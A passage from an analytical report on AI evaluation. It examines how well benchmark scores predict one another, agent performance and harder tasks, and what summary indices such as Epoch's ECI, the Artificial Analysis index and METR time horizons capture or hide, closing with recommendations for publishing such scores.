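The method has also worked on other data. On an enlarged table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error on hidden scores was 4.4 points. On a table built from the HELM leaderboard, it was 2.9 points, though guessing each benchmark's median score gives an error of only 4.1 points on that table.

### Models stronger than any seen before

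Predictions tend to fail for new models that are better than their predecessors, which is where they matter most. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from at most 50 of its questions, using other models' full results as a guide. They ran the tests on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each.

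The simplest way to estimate a model's full score is to average its results on a random sample of questions. When the researchers divided the models at random, every other method beat this estimate on more than half of the benchmarks. One of the best methods, and one of the simplest, fits a regression that predicts the full score from the answers to a random sample of questions. It reduced the average error by 37%. The choice of questions mattered less than learning how the answers relate to the full score.

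When Zhang and colleagues then used weaker models' results to predict those of the strongest models, most of the methods no longer beat the plain sample average.

An invented benchmark with 60 easy and 40 hard questions shows why. The older models solve between 10 and 60 of the easy questions and none of the hard ones. A regression fitted to their results on a sample of 30 easy and 20 hard questions doubles the number of easy questions solved and ignores the hard ones, because the older models all scored zero on them. A new model then solves all the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones, so its true score is 90%. In the sample, it solves 30 easy and 15 hard questions. The regression predicts 60%, while the sample average is 45 out of 50, which matches the true score of 90%.

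One method beat the sample average in both settings. It combines a prediction with a correction based on the new model's actual answers, so its errors shrink as the sample grows even if the prediction is poor. But the gains were modest, and they fell as the new model became less like the older ones.

BenchPress works with whole benchmarks rather than single questions, but it also has to learn from past models. Its developers acknowledge that it can't reliably predict the scores of a model with an unusual profile. They also found that it predicted the newest third of models less accurately after training on the oldest third than after training on the middle third. The 27 models in their test of new releases included small ones, such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, that were weaker than existing models. The low errors in that test are therefore weak evidence that BenchPress can predict the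 scores of a model well beyond the frontier.

### Predicting agent scores from cheaper tests

If agent tasks draw on the same ability as ordinary questions, scores on the questions, which are cheaper to run, should predict scores on the tasks. In the *PACE* study, a single agent task costs between $0.38 and $1.89 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while most of the ordinary questions cost less than two cents each. The study covers 14 models, 19 ordinary benchmarks and four agent benchmarks. One of the agent benchmarks, GAIA, consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools. The other three involve software: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots and diagrams; and SWT-Bench, in which agents write tests that expose a bug.

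The researchers left out one model at a time. Using the other 13, they chose 100 ordinary questions, mainly those on which the models' results best matched their ranking on the agent benchmark, and fitted a regression. They then used the regression to predict the omitted model's agent score.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation between predicted and actual scores | Pairs in the right order |
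|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

These results are much better than the mostly negative correlations in APTBench, possibly because APTBench compared base models with their finished versions, while *PACE* compares scores from the same models. They show that a model's answers to ordinary questions help predict its performance as an agent.

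The errors are small partly because the models' scores are close together. On SWE-bench Verified, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual scores is 0.61. If the errors are unbiased and roughly normal, guessing the average for every model would have given an error of about 2.6 points, not much worse than the predictions' 2.1. The rank correlation is 0.67, but with 14 models its 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The rank correlation fell to 0.39 when the researchers left out a step that allows for noise in the agent scores.

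Questions can predict results on an agent benchmark without resembling its tasks. Of the 100 questions chosen to predict results on SWE-bench Verified, a text-only benchmark, 63 come from two visual benchmarks, one with puzzles and one with screenshots of web pages. The researchers suggest that these visual questions best distinguish frontier models, while most of the models can already handle simple coding questions.

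This could be a sign of general ability, since success at visual puzzles would otherwise have little to do with fixing bugs. But the researchers chose from about 60,000 questions using the scores of only 13 models. Even if none of the questions were related to agent work, as many as 3,000 could correlate significantly with the agent scores by chance. These chance correlations wouldn't help predict the score of the model left out, so they can't explain the overall accuracy. But they do make the chosen questions a poor guide to the skills that agents need.

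Using more questions helped only a little. The rank correlation, averaged over the four agent benchmarks, was 0.83 with 25 questions, 0.81 with 100 and 0.86 with 500. This would make sense if the questions mostly measure how strong each model is overall. A plain average of the 19 ordinary benchmarks would be a useful comparison. If it predicted agent scores equally well, the careful selection would add nothing.

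All the agent results also come from one scaffold, OpenHands. A model that works badly with it could score low on all four agent benchmarks, as Kimi K3 did on two benchmarks in Li and colleagues' study, and ordinary questions would not reveal the problem. *PACE* also predicts new models' scores on established benchmarks, so it does not test whether a model's record predicts its results on a new kind of agent task. Ge and colleagues came closer to testing this and found that a model's success rate on three coding benchmarks only weakly predicted its results on a fourth.

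### Similar growth at very different levels

Predicting the score on a new benchmark also requires knowing how hard it is for models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* shows how much this difficulty can vary. It uses nine existing benchmarks to check whether the growth in time horizons on METR's own, mostly software-related tasks also appears on other tasks.

| Kind of task | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
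|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | – | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

In March 2025, the horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than for the other tasks. If the software horizon was 100 minutes, that puts computer use at about two minutes. The levels have changed since then, but the comparison still shows why a common trend doesn't imply a common level. Suppose that horizons in every field grow at the same rate g:

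log horizon in field i = aᵢ + g × time

Any two fields then correlate perfectly over time, whatever their starting points aᵢ, because correlation measures each field relative to its own average. Someone who knew the software horizon and the correlation could not tell whether the computer-use horizon was two minutes or two hours.

With a single measurement in a new field as the starting point, the common trend can be used to forecast later progress there. The 50-fold gap between computer use and software is about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach the earlier software level in just under two years, which agrees with METR's estimate that it was about two years behind. At the rate of self-driving, it would take more than nine years. The forecast therefore depends on the new field improving at the usual rate, which some fields, such as self-driving, don't.

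The horizons for computer use are uncertain because, where METR had only a total score for each model, it assumed that success falls with task length as quickly as it does on METR's own tasks. Under this assumption, a model that solves a fifth of a set of two-minute tasks has a horizon of about 24 seconds, but if success really falls twice as quickly with length, the horizon is about 54 seconds. An error of this size matters for a single estimate but is far too small to explain a 50-fold gap.

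The gap may have a specific cause. The OSWorld paper reports that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. A model could reason well about a spreadsheet and still fail because it clicked in the wrong place. Fixing such a bottleneck could raise scores suddenly without any change in general ability. Clicking is probably not the whole explanation, because horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image.

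How long tasks take people may not predict a new benchmark's difficulty for models either. In programming contests, problems that take people longer are much harder for models, but the length of a video hardly affects how well models answer questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether o1 could do it.

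METR also warns that its sample may favour fields where AI improves quickly. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from the sample, so similar growth rates across these benchmarks are weak evidence about most other work.

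### ARC-AGI-3 as an unfamiliar test

ARC Prize built the games in ARC-AGI-3 to be unlike the tasks that models had practised. When it launched in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%, although they could already complete coding tasks that take people hours. Their high scores on other benchmarks had not predicted this. The results also barely helped to rank the models, because differences of a few tenths of a point near zero could easily be noise. Prediction methods that learn from past scores would have had nothing to learn from, as with the hard questions in the invented benchmark.

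By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the minimal scaffold and up to 99.9% in the one that preserves its hidden reasoning. Someone who correctly predicted rapid progress in March would still have needed to know the scaffold to predict the score.

A rise in general ability could in principle produce such a jump, because success rates rise steeply once ability approaches a task's difficulty, but the rise would have to be unusually large. In the Rasch formula, a model whose ability is 5 units below the difficulty succeeds 0.7% of the time, and one half a unit above it succeeds 62% of the time. If ARC-AGI-3 scores behaved like success rates, ability would have had to rise by about 5.5 units in six months, which is seven times the standard deviation of 0.78 that Hardy, Azam and colleagues estimated for the ability common to nine agent benchmarks. The two scales may not match exactly, but a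 gap this large suggests that models also improved in ways more specific to these games, such as through practice on similar games or better use of memory over many turns.

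## How correlation changes the reading of a single summary score

A summary score replaces a model's row in the score matrix with one number. The more strongly the tests correlate across models, the less information this loses, because a model that beats another on average will usually beat it on most of the tests too. Three well-known scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and METR's time horizon, rest on different assumptions about how many abilities models have.

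### Three ways to reach one number

Epoch AI treats capability as an unobserved variable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind the index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Fitting it means finding the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The fit can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the current number of benchmarks at 41.

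Adding the same amount to every C and D or stretching the whole scale wouldn't change any prediction, so Epoch has to fix the scale, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Some benchmarks count for more than others in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), even though nobody chooses their weights. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML (a machine-learning benchmark) and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 145.4, one more point adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models at that level better. At an ECI of 165, WeirdML separates them better. The formula predicts a score of 98% on ARC-AGI, where another ECI point adds only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 on WeirdML.

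The formula represents each model's capability as a single number, so it can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what models can do, and say they chose it for simplicity.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a weighted average instead. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 of its index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category is worth 25% of the total. Tests within a category can have different weights. In a breakdown by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-step office work, counts for 15% of the total, and the other two knowledge-work tests count for 5% each.

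An average like this needs no assumption about the number of abilities. Like an economic index, it summarizes the scores but doesn't cause them. The weights reflect what the compiler thinks is important, but each test's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely its scores vary. Suppose two uncorrelated tests have equal weights, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on one and 5 on the other. The test with the wider spread then accounts for 94% of the variance in the average.

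METR's time horizon also describes an agent with one main number, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. As Kwa and colleagues point out, an agent's horizon therefore doesn't depend on which other agents METR has tested, whereas an ECI depends on the other models in the data. But METR has to assume that the time a task takes people correctly measures its difficulty for agents. That assumption fails across fields, as the much shorter horizons for computer use showed.

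### What strong correlation buys

The weights in an average, which people often criticize as arbitrary, matter less when the tests correlate strongly. Suppose an index has four categories whose scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and every pair of categories has the same correlation. The table shows how many pairs of models change order when one category's weight rises from 25% to 50%, or to 100%, with the other categories splitting any remaining weight equally.

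| Correlation between categories | Pairs that switch at 50% | Pairs that switch at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 9% |

At a correlation of 0.7, doubling the weight of one category leaves 94% of pairs of agents in the same order. Even with no correlation, 83% keep their order, because the original and reweighted averages are made up largely of the same scores. A ranking that changes little when the weights change modestly is therefore weak evidence of a general ability.

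Most of the pairs that switch places have similar overall scores. Suppose one model leads another by 12 points on the general tests and trails it by 8 on coding. Moving five percentage points of weight from the general tests to coding cuts its overall lead by one point. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55, so a one-point change could have closed the gap.

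Strong correlation also lets evaluators estimate results on tests that a model hasn't taken. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI into an expected score on each benchmark. An ECI of 150, for example, corresponds to about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. In the 2025 paper, scores predicted from the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But those results were among the data used to fit the formula, so predictions for tests a model hasn't taken would probably be worse.

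Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Combining tests seems to help, but the models span several years, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate to some extent.

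### What the number leaves out

Two models with the same summary score can still differ a good deal on a particular test. Epoch's benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with its summary score, the ECI. If scores are normally distributed, two models with the same ECI will differ by about half a standard deviation on average on a benchmark with that correlation. On the benchmark with the lowest correlation, 0.46, the average difference will be 1.0 standard deviation, not much less than the 1.13 expected for two models picked at random.

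Some of these differences follow a pattern. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have had this advantage in software, but that their shortfall in mathematics may be closing and was less than one ECI point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The pattern agrees with Epoch's earlier "Claudiness" component. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

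Small differences in a summary score often mean little. Epoch AI estimates an ECI of 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro (range 159.0 to 164.9) and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 (range 159.3 to 165.8). If these are Epoch's usual 90% intervals and the errors are independent, there is only about a 61% chance that Claude Fable 5 has the higher true value. The errors probably aren't independent, since both estimates use the same benchmark difficulties, so Epoch would need to publish an interval for the difference itself to allow a better estimate of that chance.

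The meaning of a summary score can also change over time. In September 2026, version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index weighted agents at 30%, coding at 20%, general tests at 30% and scientific reasoning at 20%, and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0. Version 5 has different categories and weights. A lower score on a newer version may therefore reflect harder tests rather than a weaker model. Epoch refits its index to all the data, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when other models or benchmarks are added, even if the model's own results stay the same.

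The size of a gain is harder to interpret than the order of models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, whose intervals depend on modelling assumptions, so a 15-point gain at one level may not equal a 15-point gain at another. The essay also objects that people build benchmarks in response to what current models can do. It suggests that a shared measurement artefact may explain why both the ECI and time horizons seemed to rise faster in 2024. If so, the agreement between the two scores is weaker confirmation than it looks.

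### Correlation that adds information and correlation that removes it

Correlation between tasks helps a summary score only if it comes from the ability the score is meant to measure. For example, in two invented sets of ten tasks, every pair of tasks within each set correlates at 0.5, but in one set half of that correlation comes from an answer format that some models handle badly.

| | Only ability is shared | Ability and format are shared |
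|---|---|---|
| Share of each task's variance from ability | 50% | 25% |
| Share from the format | 0% | 25% |
| Share specific to the task | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation between any two tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the ten-task average's variance from ability | 91% | 45% |

The two correlation tables are identical, but one average measures ability well and the other mostly measures something else. The format causes local dependence, which Hardy, Reuel and colleagues also found on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

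Local dependence makes a set of tasks less informative than its size suggests. Suppose each of n tasks measures ability with an error of variance 1, and any two errors correlate at c. The error of the average then has variance (1 + (n − 1)c)/n. With independent errors, it would be 1/n. The related tasks are therefore worth

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The same formula converts a leaderboard of related models into an equivalent, smaller number of independent ones. At c = 0.5, ten tasks count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent tasks, and no number of tasks can count as more than 2. If an agent solves half of the ten, the standard error of its success rate is about 37 percentage points, compared with 16 if the errors were independent.

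The correlation to use in this formula is the one that remains between benchmarks after accounting for ability. Epoch's median of 0.73 is unsuitable because it includes the correlation due to ability, and using it would imply that any number of benchmarks is worth at most 1.4 independent ones. The remaining correlation depends on how many abilities one assumes. If models differ in coding skill as well as general ability, an analysis with one factor will count the coding skill as local dependence. Whether to treat that dependence as a nuisance or a finding depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

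METR groups related tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families, and the 66 very short SWAA tasks to only five. To allow for this relatedness, Kwa and colleagues weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of ten therefore has a total weight of about 3.2, which equals its effective number if the errors correlate at 0.24. If they correlate at 0.5, the family still counts for too much. The adjustment is large for SWAA, where it reduces the total weight from 66 to at most 18.

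Kwa and colleagues also resample whole families when they calculate confidence intervals, so that a large family doesn't make the results look too precise. They found that the trend in time horizons barely depends on the weighting. The ECI has no such adjustment. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

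### Two agents that both score 50%

Even with independent tasks and perfect grading, an average can hide which tasks an agent solves. Suppose a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. A "step" agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while a "scattered" agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Both score 50%, so they also get the same value on any index fitted to benchmark totals. The scattered agent solves some hard tasks, which the step agent never does, but it also fails half the easy ones, so only the step agent can be trusted with easy work.

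To tell such agents apart, Dhar and colleagues draw on a measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021. It starts from a curve ψ(h), the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. The area under the curve is the agent's capability:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent with a given capability is as general as possible if it solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond. In that case, 2∫hψ(h) dh equals Ψ². If some of its successes come at higher difficulties, with failures below them, the integral is larger. The spread measures the excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

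spread = √(2∫hψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

| | Step agent | Scattered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 |
| 2∫hψ(h) dh | 25 | 50 |
| Spread | 0 | 5 |
| Generality | infinite | 0.2 |

This measure distinguishes the two agents, whereas the variance of an agent's pass-or-fail results does not. An agent that solves all the very easy tasks and no others still counts as fully general, so generality is informative only alongside capability.

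Dhar and colleagues define the spread differently, as how widely successes are scattered around their average difficulty. Oddly, under their definition, an agent that solved everything up to difficulty 8 would count as less general than the scattered agent, because its spread would be slightly larger (6.53 versus 6.45).

METR's method includes a related quantity, a slope β for each agent, which would be infinite for the step agent and zero for the scattered one. With a slope of zero, the predicted success rate is 50% at every length, so the scattered agent has no definite time horizon. Real agents fall between the two. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. If the factor is five, an agent would succeed on about 88% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long.

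A 50% success rate at one difficulty can have different causes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help on the mixed third but not on the tasks it always fails.

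The result also depends on how one defines difficulty. If difficulty means the time a task takes people, an agent that is good at coding and bad at clicking on things will have failures scattered across the difficulty range. If it means how often other agents fail, tasks with a lot of clicking will move to the hard end, and the same agent's results may look like a step, with successes below some level of difficulty and failures above it. The second definition also makes the measure depend on other systems again, which it was supposed to avoid.

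### Profiles of ability

Knowing that an agent is scattered isn't enough to predict which tasks it will fail. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) describes the tasks as well as the models. The ADeLe Team defines 18 capabilities in advance, including comprehension, attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and uses a written rubric for each to rate how much of it a task demands. Plotting a model's success rate against each demand gives a profile of 18 curves instead of a single score. The profile can be compared with the demands of a new task to predict how the model will do on it.

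The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis can't provide such a profile, because it misses any capability that all models of a generation have or all lack. Models also change every few months, which may be why different studies have found one, two or three factors.

Rating the demands can also show what a benchmark measures. For nine of the 14 benchmarks the team examined, the ratings indicated none of the capabilities that the designers claimed to test. A summary score built from such tests could have a label like "reasoning" that doesn't describe what it measures.

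The team used the profiles to predict the results of 15 models. On average, the predictions ranked a success above a failure 82% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks and 80% of the time for unfamiliar tasks. The small drop suggests that the profiles carry over to new kinds of question, but it doesn't show that 18 dimensions are necessary. Ge and colleagues got 76% to 84% on coding benchmarks using a single ability score for each agent and a difficulty estimated from each task's description. The two studies use different data, so a fair test would compare one-dimensional and 18-dimensional predictions on the same tasks.

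The team also considers it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three capabilities and that their abilities are jagged. But models that are all uneven in the same way can still differ along a single dimension. The argument does show that a single factor doesn't measure weaknesses that all models share, which a profile can reveal.

The choice of 18 scales is also open to dispute. The team says the initial list isn't that important if researchers then check which dimensions predict results. That makes the method flexible, but it means good predictions don't show that the listed capabilities are real. The first version of ADeLe dates from March 2025, and its developers acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The 15 models include o1 and GPT-4o but no current agent, and the scales would probably need to cover demands such as recovering from errors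 over many steps.

A simpler profile keeps the benchmarks and changes their weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for professions, weighted by how often each capability appears in real work. Its finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% of the weight to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. Such an index suits an employer better than one general total, but it is still an average and can hide a weakness in any one component.

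### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure how well a system performs across tasks instead of trying to measure its intelligence. They consider intelligence too poorly defined to be a target, and argue that supposed tests of it are poor predictors of other test results. Their plots show that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, or on tests of question answering and extracting names from text.

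This evidence is limited because people's votes depend on style as well as ability, and a weak relationship with one set of puzzles is little evidence about an index built from many tests. Epoch's *FAQ*, by contrast, compares the ECI to an IQ test that captures a broad underlying capability. Unlike a plain average of known results, an unobserved variable is also useful for estimating missing scores, whether or not it causes the results.

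Measuring generality instead of intelligence still requires difficult choices. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over an environment of tasks, which gives the step agent and the scattered agent the same value. They then argue that the average is inadequate and that evaluation must depend on the shape of the curve. Someone also has to decide which tasks belong in the environment and how common each one is, which again means choosing weights. Their proposal at least makes that choice visible, whereas the word "intelligence" can suggest that the tests are interchangeable.

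### Safety thresholds for one capability

According to Kwa and colleagues, many leading developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A general score is a poor substitute for those measures, even when the correlations are high. Suppose skill at cyberattacks correlates at 0.8 with a summary score, and extra safeguards are required when that skill is more than two standard deviations above average. A model 1.5 standard deviations above average on the summary score would have an expected cyber skill 1.2 standard deviations above average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around that value. Its chance of exceeding the threshold is about 9%. If ten such models vary independently around the expected value, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is about 61%.

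A summary score may also leave out the relevant tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch had to add 34 of them to build a Cyber ECI. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general one, so a threshold set on the general index could not have applied to it.

A fixed number of points on a specialised index would not make a good threshold either. Epoch scales its domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, and warns against using them to judge long-term progress in a field. Refitting the index could also move a model across the threshold without any change in its abilities. A threshold based on specified tasks, such as breaking into a particular kind of system using a given scaffold, would avoid both problems, but the tasks have to be hard enough. METR considers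 measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present task suite, so it couldn't tell whether an agent had passed a threshold of 100 hours, for example.

An agent can be dangerous without being broadly capable. The scattered agent is less general than the step agent and fails half of the easiest tasks, but it can do half of the hardest ones, and someone misusing it may need only one success. Developers can also train a skill separately, as Liu and colleagues did in their four environments, so a dangerous skill could improve while the summary score hardly changed. A jump in the summary score is a good reason to run tests for specific dangerous skills early, but those tests are still needed when the score is low.

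### What to publish with a summary score

Readers could judge a summary score much better if its publisher also gave:

- the score on every component, including which scores are missing and how the publisher estimated them
- the weights or fitted slopes, and the ranking under a few other reasonable choices
- correlations between the components among models of similar age and size
- an uncertainty interval for the difference between neighbouring models, calculated with related tasks grouped together
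- success rates at several levels of difficulty, with repeated runs of each task
- the version of the index, the scaffold and the reasoning setting
- direct test results for any capability that has a safety threshold
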